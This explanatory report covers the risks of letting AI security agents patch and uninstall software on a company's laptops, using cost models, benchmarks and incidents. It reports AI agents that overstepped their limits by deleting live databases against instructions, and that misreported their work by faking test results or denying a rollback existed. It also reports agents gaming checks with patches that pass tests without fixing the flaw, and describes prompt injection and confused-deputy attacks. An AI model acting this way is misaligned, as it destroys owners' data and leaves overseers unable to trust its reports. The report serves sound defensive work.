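An agent that misunderstands the archiving tool may make the same mistake on every laptop. Suppose all 400 laptops have snapshots and Larkfield asks the reviewer a single question covering all of them. Approval prevents 400 × $15, or $6,000, of expected harm, but two days of exposure cost $24,000, so the agent should still act without asking. This calculation assumes that 400 broken laptops cost 400 times as much as one. Larkfield's staff can restore one laptop in an hour, but if all of them fail at once, most employees can't work for days. If the longer outage raises the harm to $5,000 per laptop, approval prevents $30,000 of expected harm and the agent should ask.

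A staged rollout is better than either changing every laptop at once or waiting. If the agent changes four laptops and checks them before continuing, a mistake that shows up in the checks costs about $4,000, while the same mistake on all 400 at once would cost $2 million.

Errors can also build on each other, for example when an agent wrongly records that a program is unused and later relies on that record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of this. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and to review none otherwise. If errors spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when each one looks too minor to check. In the paper's example, the harm per action is a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the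 actions. The numbers are illustrative, but the result supports checking a sample of an agent's low-risk work.

A break-in can also spread to other machines. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation as a network in which an attacker can move between machines that trust each other, and can do so more easily when many flaws remain unfixed. A laptop with little of value on it may still give access to the payroll database. The loss *L* must then include that database, so the $30,000 figure understates the cost of waiting.

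### Losses that fall on other people

A company that counts only its own losses will tend to wait too long. Larkfield's $500,000 estimate for the payroll database might cover the investigation, repairs and lost work, but thieves could also use the bank details to steal from current and former employees. If those employees lost another $5 million, a week's wait would cost $3,850 instead of $350. That would be more than the $3,000 saved by waiting, so Larkfield should then patch immediately.

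Breakages can also harm people outside the organization. If a bad patch stops a hospital's appointment system, most of the harm falls on patients. *B* and *H* should include such harm even though it is hard to price, because leaving it out counts it as zero.

Software makers and their customers also impose costs on each other through their patching schedules. *Security Patch Management* models a maker that chooses when to release patches and a company that chooses when to install them. Each may choose a schedule that suits itself but not the other, which makes their combined cost higher than necessary. Sharing the cost of patching can align the two schedules.

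### Rare disasters

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million has an expected cost of $50. An insurer with many independent customers may reasonably treat it as a $50 loss, but losing $50 million would bankrupt Larkfield, and no number of small savings on other days would make up for that.

Nobody can measure very small chances of error from experience either. Suppose an irreversible action could cost $50 million if the agent is wrong, the reviewer catches half of all errors, and asking costs $80. If the chance of error is one in 10,000, approval prevents $2,500 of expected harm, so the agent should ask. If it is one in a million, approval prevents only $25, so the agent should act without asking. Larkfield would need about three million such actions without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below one in a million.

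Fixed rules for when to stop and ask avoid the need for that estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent ask a person whenever its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. Even a confident agent must therefore ask before taking an irreversible or over-budget action. But this approach doesn't account for the harm that waiting can do, such as when attackers encrypt every machine in the meantime. If Larkfield's agent finds that only an irreversible database upgrade will fix a flaw under attack, it could ask for permission to upgrade and block the attackers' route with a firewall rule while it waits. The firewall rule may stop the payroll for a few hours, but someone can remove it.

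## How reliable are AI agents at fixing vulnerabilities?

AI agents can write correct fixes for many vulnerabilities without help, but on difficult ones a large share of their fixes leave the flaw open or break something else. Published success rates range from 26 percent to more than 80 percent, depending mostly on which vulnerabilities the researchers chose and what they counted as a fix. Nearly all of this evidence concerns fixes to source code. Researchers know much less about how well agents patch or uninstall software on live machines, which is what Larkfield needs them to do.

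### The 1Password study and its critics

The lowest of those figures comes from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password-manager company 1Password. The researchers asked the AI models ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the mail server Exim. The maintainers' own fix for each vulnerability had touched several files, functions or code paths. All six vulnerabilities had become public between March and May 2026. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that models may have seen the fixes for older vulnerabilities in their training data, which would make them look better than they are.

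Each model produced 540 patches for each vulnerability, or 6,480 in all. The researchers varied how the model worked (a single attempt, repeated attempts with an automatic check, or free exploration). They also used nine different prompts for each flaw, some with wrong information about its cause or remedy. They set aside 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the published fix. The results for the other 6,080 appear in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

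- 26.0 percent fixed the vulnerability, added no new one and didn't materially change what the application does.
- 20.1 percent fixed the vulnerability and added no new one, but wrongly changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input.
- 53.9 percent left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both.

A patch counted as a fix only if it closed every known route of attack. Even so, more than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile, because they blocked the way to dangerous code but left the code in place. Spring AI, one of the six programs, passed users' text to a component that evaluates expressions and could be made to run an attacker's commands. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the text before it reached the component. An attacker may find a way to write the same command without those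 characters, so a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted version.

The security company Trail of Bits published a critical review in September 2026. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and the researchers used the default reasoning settings instead of the highest. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied.

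The 86 percent and the 26 percent can both be right, because a patch that stops the supplied exploit may still let a slightly different input through or block legitimate uses. Trail of Bits itself calls 86 percent far too generous as a measure of repair. The two percentages also cover different sets of patches, so the difference between them isn't the share of fixes that only look right.

The complaint about misleading prompts is fair, but those prompts explain only a little of the failure. With correct guidance the share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent, and with wrong guidance it fell to 15 percent. This comparison can't settle the complaint about reasoning settings, because those settings applied to every attempt. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have held the models back, and says it chose them to imitate plausible working conditions for developers.

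*Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, points out that the study has no human baseline, and says that in the two code bases where the paper does examine human fixes, the first human fix was also defective. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The best available figure for human fixes comes from Li and Paxson, who found that about 11 percent of vulnerabilities had an incomplete or harmful fix. However, that figure covers ordinary flaws as well as hard ones, and counts only the mistakes that somebody later corrected.

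The grading also has a weakness. Each of the two models graded both its own patches and the other's. The researchers averaged the two grades and had people review disagreements. On a separate benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading 85 percent of the time. Errors at that rate could move the 26 percent figure several points in either direction, but are unlikely to raise it to 86 percent.

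An attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. At a 26 percent success rate, each clean fix takes roughly $10 of computing, which is trivial. Identifying which patches are clean is the expensive part. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that someone who understands the code well enough to judge such a patch often understands it well enough to have written one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the company that generating patches has outpaced verifying them, and recommended checking patches by running them rather than reading them, with experts as the final reviewers.

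These results apply to hard vulnerabilities. Wheeler considers AI especially good at fixing flaws that need a change to one line or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has pointed out what to fix.

### Fixes that stop the crash but leave the cause

Most tests of AI patching run a known exploit, called a proof of concept, against the patched program and count the patch as a success if the program no longer crashes. An agent can therefore pass without repairing the cause, by switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking that one input. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measures how much this affects test results.

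Researchers tested AI patches for 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects with four checks. The patched program had to build, survive ten runs of the proof-of-concept input that triggers the bug, pass the project's existing tests, and pass the tests the original developers wrote for their own fix. The developers' tests check whether the program correctly handles inputs similar to the harmful one.

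A bug in PHP's range() function shows why the last check matters. The function lists the values between two endpoints, and it crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty array. PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition that decided how to treat endpoints of different types. A more defensive patch checks for text at both ends and reports an error otherwise. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. However, the defensive patch rejects a number at one end and a number written as text at the other, which PHP is supposed to accept. A website that relied on this behavior would stop working after the update.

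| | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 101 patches stopped the crash, but 33 of them failed the developers' tests. The existing tests caught very few of those 33, so an organisation that relies on its existing tests to vet AI patches would accept most of the bad ones.

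The figure in the last column rose by 17 points from the oldest model to the newest, while the share that stopped the crash rose by 12.5. Le and colleagues call the first improvement marginal, but their numbers don't support that. With only 112 bugs, either change could be off by several points. The developers' tests are a strict standard. A patch can fail them because the flaw is still open, because it breaks a valid use, or perhaps because it handles an unusual input in a reasonable way that the developers didn't choose.

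The study also found that some agents got the answers from the test environment. One agent with web access fetched the published fix within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history, found an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line for line, as a sensible human developer might have done. Set-up mistakes can also make agents look worse than they are. One agent wrote a correct fix, but the grading program recorded a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the developers' test file. Such clashes affected up to 32 percent of cases in one run.

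Small differences in instructions also matter. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the C and C++ programs raised the share of crashes it stopped from 72 to 92 percent. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, turns these findings into questions for a vendor, such as whether its success rate includes the maintainers' tests and whether the agent had internet access.

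Newer benchmarks try to close these gaps. *PatchBench* (2026) has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. It moves vulnerabilities into different code and rewrites parts of that code so that a memorised patch won't fit. According to Wheeler, agents solved roughly half the tasks, the best one solved 59 percent, and every agent failed on 67 tasks. Together, the agents therefore solved 146 tasks, about 20 more than the best agent alone, but benefiting from this in practice would require a way to tell which patches were correct.

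*CWE-bench* (2026) requires more because the agent must find the vulnerability before repairing it, and a patch counts only if it blocks the exploit and preserves the program's behaviour. The benchmark keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private so that no agent can learn the answers.

The people who maintain a program may reject a change even if it passes the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. These were general programming tasks rather than security fixes, and unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism.

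Agents have improved quickly. An early Google system fixed 15 percent of a set of crashes, according to Meta (2025). In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, Claude Code with a 2025 model correctly patched 33 of 63 vulnerabilities, and the best combinations of agent and model from early 2026 patched about 45. General-purpose coding agents also do well against specialised ones. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java vulnerabilities and the best purpose-built system repaired 13. A vulnerability counted as repaired if the crash stopped and the functional tests passed, but patches that meet this standard can still fail the developers' own tests.

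All the models in these tests are older than the best ones of December 2026, which probably do better. It's hard to guess how much better from the older scores, because the same model can score very differently on two tests. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 was one of the two models behind 1Password's 26 percent result, but it fixed more than 80 percent on another benchmark of real vulnerabilities.

### What agents have done without help

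A benchmark score also doesn't show whether an agent has fixed real software by itself. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the evidence on this question up to 7 November 2026. It divided the work into finding a vulnerability, proving it is real, writing a patch, and checking a patch, and rated each task from 0 to 5. At level 4, the agent completes the task on a given program without human intervention, though a person may check the result afterwards. AI agents did much of the collecting and rating, and two of the human authors reviewed all 128 entries.

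Agents had reached level 4 on all four tasks by October 2025. By then, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The survey also rates accuracy, and patching lags on that measure. Publicly available systems find and prove vulnerabilities about as accurately as experts. Their patches are mostly correct, but each one is still worth checking. Only systems restricted to selected partners have reached expert accuracy in patching and in checking patches.

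The main evidence for that last rating is OpenAI's Defense Factory, where 0.53 percent of the fixes had to be rolled back. That is very low, but rollbacks mostly reveal fixes that broke something rather than incomplete ones. Li and Paxson found that incomplete fixes go uncorrected for a median of about six months. The Defense Factory reached this rating around September 2026, so most of its incomplete fixes, if there are any, would not have been discovered yet.

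Lbath and colleagues find the evidence weakest for checking patches. Independent parties have confirmed the best results in finding and proving vulnerabilities. Outsiders can at least check developers' reports on patching, but most of the evidence on checking patches is developers' own claims. This is partly because anyone can run a working exploit to confirm that a vulnerability exists. Proving a patch correct is harder, since it requires showing that no other input can exploit the vulnerability and that the software's behavior is otherwise unchanged. Also, if a developer publishes only the patches its checker accepted, outsiders cannot count the correct ones it rejected.

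The checker's accuracy matters a great deal when many of the patches are bad. Suppose a checker judges 85 percent of good patches and 85 percent of bad ones correctly. If 26 percent of the patches are good, it accepts about 22 good ones and 11 bad ones out of every 100 it checks, so a third of the accepted patches are bad. If 60 percent are good, it accepts 51 good ones and 6 bad ones, so about a tenth of the accepted patches are bad. A checker that is adequate for easy vulnerabilities can therefore let through too many bad patches for hard ones, where fewer of the patches are good.

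The survey measures accuracy as the share of delivered results that are correct. This helps a buyer judge how much review the results need, but it gives little indication of how many vulnerabilities an agent gave up on. The figure of 72 CodeMender fixes also doesn't include the number of attempts.

### Agents on live machines

Lbath and colleagues do not rate the installation of fixes because there is no comparable way to check it. Some researchers have begun to build such checks for related tasks. They let an agent change a running system, then test the system itself.

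*DeployBench* (2026) gives an agent a research paper, its code and a nearly empty Linux machine in the cloud. The agent has to install the right software, resolve version conflicts and decide when the machine is ready to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden program then checks whether the machine is ready. Administrators need these skills, and so does a security agent installing a patch that depends on other updates. But the machine starts with no users and no jobs to interrupt, so removing the wrong package harms nobody. The test therefore leaves out the danger on Larkfield's payroll laptop, where the agent could disrupt what was already there.

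An agent's work on a computer network is also hard to grade, because two different configurations can both be correct. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (Frigo, Saladino and colleagues, 2026) describes NetLLMeval, a system that runs an emulated network and works out the right result from how that network behaves, rather than comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer. This approach would suit tests of mitigation, such as whether a new firewall rule blocks an attacker but still lets the payroll application reach its database.

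*FDE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to Larkfield's situation. Its 136 tasks include repairing a message broker that keeps crashing, replacing a database credential and releasing a service without dropping requests. Before using the benchmark on agents, its developers tried some strategies that should fail, including doing nothing. Doing nothing scored above zero on 65 tasks and reached 0.75 on 20 of them, presumably because most of a broken system still works. An agent that repairs very little can therefore get a respectable average score, so a reader needs to know how far that score exceeds the score for doing nothing.

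Most tests of AI agents in vulnerability management stop before anyone changes a machine. Arifin and colleagues tested how well AgenticVM shortens a list of scanner findings and fills in missing severity data, along with its speed and cost. It predicted the eight attributes that make up a CVSS score with 89.3 percent accuracy. If that is the accuracy for each attribute and errors are independent, it would get all eight right only about 40 percent of the time. Errors probably cluster in vague descriptions, which would make the true share higher. AgenticVM can also send low-confidence predictions to a person. Because it only advises and leaves the approval of destructive or live changes to a person, the results support using it to sort a backlog but don't include an error rate for carrying out its advice.

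### Patching or removing, hidden users, and knowing when to stop

None of these tests measures the decisions that matter most for the archiving tool. In a patching benchmark, the agent receives a flaw and must change the code to fix it, so the result can't show whether the agent would have recognised that uninstalling the program was better. An agent that chose to uninstall may lose marks. Le and colleagues list disabling a feature among the ways to pass a test without fixing anything. They are right where developers are concerned, but disabling a feature that nobody uses can be an administrator's best response.

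The tests also don't measure whether an agent notices hidden dependencies on the vulnerable software. In a benchmark, the proof of concept and the functional tests define what the program has to do. Neither would cover anything like Larkfield's payroll script, so an agent could get a perfect score on *PatchBench* and still uninstall the tool from the payroll laptop.

The scores also don't reward an agent for stopping when it is unsure. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because the owner believes the problem is solved. Yet in a pass-or-fail test, an agent that submits such a patch gets zero, the same as an agent that admits it has no good fix. An agent trained on these scores loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point. A better test would score a wrong fix below an honest refusal, and would also count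 refusals, since an agent that always refuses is useless.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that, across the field, researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable. According to the review, a final success rate doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its task or respected its permissions. Incidents in which agents damaged real systems show what can go wrong, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many jobs went well.

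Larkfield could fill part of the gap with its own test. Staff would copy several kinds of laptop and set up some of the copies to use the archiving tool, through a nightly task, a script on a shared drive, or a job that runs once a year. On other copies nothing would need the tool, so an agent that never removes anything would also fail. A few copies would have too little evidence to decide, and there the right answer would be to ask. Staff would then check whether each planted job still runs, instead of relying on the agent's report.

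The worked example in the previous section assumed that the agent has a 3 percent chance of being wrong about an uninstall. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher, Larkfield would need about 100 trials without an error. The trials would have to use laptops with different setups, because an agent that finds a nightly script on one laptop will probably find it on every identical copy.

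## What goes wrong when an agent has administrator rights?

Mistakes on Larkfield's test copies harm nobody, but a security agent needs administrator rights to work on the real laptops, and a single wrong command run with those rights can wipe a disk.

Patching a machine is hard without administrator rights. Windows and Linux stop ordinary accounts from changing system files so that a malicious attachment can't easily take over the whole machine, but many patches have to replace those files. The installer may also have to restart a background service, and an uninstaller may have to delete a program that every user shares.

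Administrator rights let an agent do far more than patching or uninstalling software requires. An agent that can replace a vulnerable program with a patched one can also replace it with any other program, and if it can restart the antivirus service, it can also leave it off. It can usually read other users' files as well. If one of those files contains the password to the payroll database, the agent can reach the payroll server, which nobody meant it to access.

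Ordinary update software has long had administrator rights too, and CrowdStrike's faulty update showed how much damage such software can do. An agent adds another risk because it writes its own commands, partly in response to text it has just read. An attacker who hijacks the agent gets all its rights, because the operating system checks which account a command comes from, not why the agent issued it.

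### Agents that damaged live systems

The best-documented cases involve coding agents, which write and run software for developers, rather than security agents.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. It also reportedly made up test results. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data anyway.

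The main missing safeguard was separation between the development and live databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating the two databases automatically. It also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin wasn't sure whether the agent had invented its answer about the rollback or didn't know the feature existed. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, so Lemkin could have checked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

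In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, gave Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in staging, a practice copy of the live system. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes what happened next. When a login didn't match, the agent looked for another one instead of asking Crane. In an unrelated file it found a token, a string of characters that works like a password, for PocketOS's account at the hosting company Railway. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and the backups, erasing them within nine seconds. According to Crane's account, reposted on Readwise, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and the newest backup he could recover was three months old.

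Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that it had extended the 48-hour window to commands sent by programs. It also recovered Crane's data, according to daily.dev.

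People disagreed about who was to blame. Crane complained that Railway had not asked for confirmation, and Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway's later account appears to admit some fault. Commenters on Brian Lovin's site blamed Crane for not keeping a separate backup. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, stresses that the agent ignored written instructions not to run destructive commands. All of them have a point. A token that worked only on staging would have prevented the deletion, and either an undo period or a separate backup would have made it much less serious.

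Amazon's cloud business had a similar failure in 2025. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) relays a news report that one of Amazon's internal coding agents, asked to help troubleshoot, chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live environment. The systems that customers use to analyse their costs were down for about 13 hours. Rebuilding from scratch is often sensible on a developer's test machine, but the agent evidently had enough access to do it in a live environment.

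Halamish and Tokarev, of the data-security company Cyera, also tried to count such cases. In 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, they found 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker being involved. Deletions of data or code account for 65 of their cases, mostly by coding agents that could act without confirmation. The counts are rough. An AI model sorted the reports before people reviewed the results, and the three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither the 188 nor the study's wider total of 344. Reports rose sharply from December 2025, but so did the use of coding agents, so the increase doesn't mean that each agent became more dangerous.

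### The missing cases involving security agents

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public account of a security agent damaging a live system with a faulty patch or a mistaken removal. This is weak evidence of safety, because security agents allowed to change live machines are newer and rarer than coding agents, and companies have little reason to publicise their failures. OpenAI had to roll back some of its Defense Factory's fixes, so faulty patches certainly occur.

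A series of outages in November 2026 came closest. Within about a week, customers of several large US banks lost access to services, and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked both to botched patches for vulnerabilities, according to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026). AI models had found many of the flaws, and staff were rushing to fix them before attackers could use similar models. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

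The NSA blamed the outage on "scheduled routine maintenance", according to Tucker and Toropin (2026) in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence traced it to patches for PHP. The two explanations are compatible, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. None of these accounts attributes the patching to an AI agent. At Bank of America, 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors were working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, which suggests that people were doing much of the patching.

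### Misread instructions and narrow tools

An agent can misjudge how much a request covers. Halamish and Tokarev describe a user who asked a coding agent to close one cryptocurrency trade. The agent wrote code that moved nearly all the user's available balance, about $1,400, into another trading account. At Larkfield, an administrator might ask the agent to "clean up the archiving tool", meaning only the program, and the agent might delete the archives too.

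Narrow tools limit the damage such a misunderstanding can cause. Larkfield could give the agent a tool that only uninstalls a named program from a named laptop, instead of a full command line that accepts any command the account may run. A small conventional program would hold the administrator rights. Before carrying out a request, it would check that the laptop is on an approved list and has a recent snapshot. The agent could still remove the wrong program, but it could not delete the archives.

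Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that deleted databases are failures of tools rather than agents. His company, Prisma, makes database software, and its newest version no longer includes the command that resets a database. This stops an agent from using that command, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent used the hosting company's controls instead.

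Narrow tools also make an agent less flexible, which is a serious drawback when a laptop needs an unusual repair. But the agent mostly needs flexibility while it investigates. To find the payroll script, it has to search scheduled tasks and read script files, which it can do with read-only tools. It needs permission to change the machine only for the final step.

### The wrong machine and the wrong credentials

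The PocketOS agent mistook what it was deleting for part of the staging system. In July 2026 another coding agent, running Claude Opus 5, destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for the test one, and backups restored only part of the data. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes the July incident as a lesson in the harm that unlimited rights can cause. Test and live systems are easy to confuse because a good test copy looks almost exactly like the original. A label such as "production" in the machine's name helps only if the agent checks for it.

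Separate credentials make the mistake harmless, because the agent's login for the test copy can't delete anything on the live system. The agent must also have no access to the live login. Railway found that the PocketOS token was long-lived, covered the whole account, and had been left on a developer's machine.

The usual advice is to issue credentials that expire soon after the job. An agent or a thief can't use an expired token found in an old file. But a short lifetime alone doesn't prevent accidents, because a token that lasts 15 minutes is valid for a hundred times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. The token also has to be limited to particular machines and actions. For agents that write code, Czarniak recommends tokens that work only on the part of the code under review. The equivalent at Larkfield would be a credential that lets the agent update the archiving tool on one laptop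 for half an hour.

The system should also recheck permission before each action. Suppose the agent gets permission on Monday to remove the tool from a laptop, and on Tuesday the finance department moves its payroll script, which needs the tool, to that laptop. If the agent removes the tool on Wednesday without checking again, it will break the payroll.

### Goals taken literally and rules outside the model

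In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and the cybersecurity agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Installing security updates requires restarts, which reduce uptime, so the agent disables the updates. This improves uptime but makes the system easier to attack. The example is hypothetical, but in research summarised in the OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026), agents operating desktop computers deleted databases and disabled firewalls while pursuing their tasks.

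A goal of fewer vulnerabilities can go wrong in a similar way. An agent judged on how many findings remain open could uninstall software that people need, or exclude the machines with the most findings from the scan. Larkfield can add further goals, such as keeping the payroll running, but it is unlikely to think of everything the agent should leave alone.

It could also write prohibitions into the agent's instructions. Lemkin and Crane had both done this, and their agents broke the rules anyway. A confirmation box isn't much better if the agent can fill it in itself. Software outside the model therefore needs to enforce some rules by refusing forbidden commands, whatever the agent's reasons. In the uptime example, the agent's account would lack permission to change the update settings.

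An agent with administrator rights on a laptop can usually change the rules stored on that laptop, so the rules have to be on a separate system, such as a central server that controls the update settings for all 400 laptops. The agent must have no rights on that server, and the agencies add that it must not be able to increase its own privileges. Railway's 48-hour delay is also outside the agent's control, provided the agent has no command for emptying the bin early.

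### Planted instructions and unauthorised requests

A security agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including release notes, vulnerability reports and logs of attempted attacks. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. Czarniak warns that even comments in source code can contain such instructions, for example to ignore a vulnerability. Filters catch some of these instructions, but some AI companies admit that the problem may never be solved, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*.

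It is safer to assume that some planted instructions will get through and to limit what they can achieve. The agencies suggest giving different functions to separate agents. At Larkfield, one agent could read release notes but not change anything, and could pass on only a program name and version number. A second agent could install that version only if it appears on an independent list of approved updates. An attacker who fooled the first agent might delay a patch or get the wrong approved version installed, but couldn't make the second agent run arbitrary commands.

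In the agencies' other main example, an organisation gives an update agent broad rights to write files on company devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. The patch makes the request look routine, but deleting the logs destroys records that could have revealed an intrusion.

Security specialists call an agent a confused deputy when someone without the rights to do something gets the agent to do it with its own rights. The system should check each part of the request against the rights of the person who made it, so that the agent can't delete logs for this employee, who has no right to delete them. The agent shouldn't have that right either, since it doesn't need it to install patches. The firewall could also immediately send each log entry to a separate server, where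 the agent can't change or delete it.

### False reports of success

The same kind of log helps when an agent misreports its own work. Replit's agent gave Lemkin false test results and false information about the rollback. Halamish and Tokarev found 23 cases of what they call silent integrity failure, such as an AI system inventing records or hiding broken code behind fake test results. These failures are probably undercounted more than deletions are, because a missing database is hard to overlook.

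An agent can report a false result without meaning to deceive. Czarniak describes how an agent testing whether a flaw is exploitable might accidentally crash an unrelated program and take the crash as confirmation. An agent checking a patch could make the opposite mistake. For example, its test might never reach the vulnerable program, and it might take the lack of a crash as proof that the patch worked.

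If the agent can edit the log, the log may match a false report from the agent. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and comparing their reports with independent monitoring. Even an accurate log might show only that the uninstaller finished without an error on the payroll laptop, so Larkfield would still need a health check that tests whether payroll still works.

### Stopping an agent

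The agencies also want people to be able to interrupt an agent while it works. This can't depend on the agent's cooperation, because an agent that has ignored one instruction may ignore an order to stop. A more reliable control is a separate system that the agent can't change, which cancels the agent's credentials and ends its connections.

Somebody also has to notice the problem. Halamish and Tokarev cite a user who left a coding agent unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted much of the computer's main drive. At PocketOS, even an attentive person would have been too slow. If a security agent took nine seconds to wipe each of Larkfield's 400 laptops, one after another, it would finish in an hour. An administrator who stopped it after ten minutes would already have lost 66.

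An automatic limit works faster. For example, the system that issues credentials could give the agent access to only four laptops at a time, and to no more until a separate check finds those four healthy. The agent then couldn't damage a fifth laptop before the first four had passed. It also couldn't skip the staged rollout, as it could with rights to every laptop.

Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage. A laptop that loses its connection in the middle of a system update may not start again, and an interrupted database upgrade may leave only half the files in the new format. The stop control should normally let the current installation finish and block the next one. But if the agent is deleting files, the control should stop it immediately. Larkfield therefore needs both kinds of stop and has to test them before an emergency.

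## Does human approval catch an agent's mistakes?

Human approval catches only some of an agent's mistakes. In recent experiments, people stopped between 14 and 76 percent of the actions they should have refused, depending on the test and on what information the approval request included. None of these tests involved patching or uninstalling software, so the figures are only a rough guide for Larkfield.

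### What a reviewer would need to know

Suppose Larkfield's agent asks permission to run a command that uninstalls the archiving tool from one laptop. The command is correct, but the reviewer can't see that running it would be a mistake without knowing that this is the laptop with the payroll script. For a patch, the reviewer would need to know what else depends on the current version, when the machine can restart, and whether other users have reported faults.

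*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. Requests usually show only the command. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

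The mistake may also lie in a step before the one the human is asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who doesn't know what went into the file has no reason to refuse. Similarly, if Larkfield's agent has wrongly recorded the archiving tool as unused, a request to "remove an unused program" looks sensible.

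### How often people refuse a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of something similar. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

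The testers had no project to protect, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, so a careful administrator may well do better. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, in the earlier example of a $20,000 mistake on a laptop, approval was worth its cost only if the reviewer caught more than about 13 percent of errors. The testers' average barely meets that threshold, and their rate after 50 requests falls below it.

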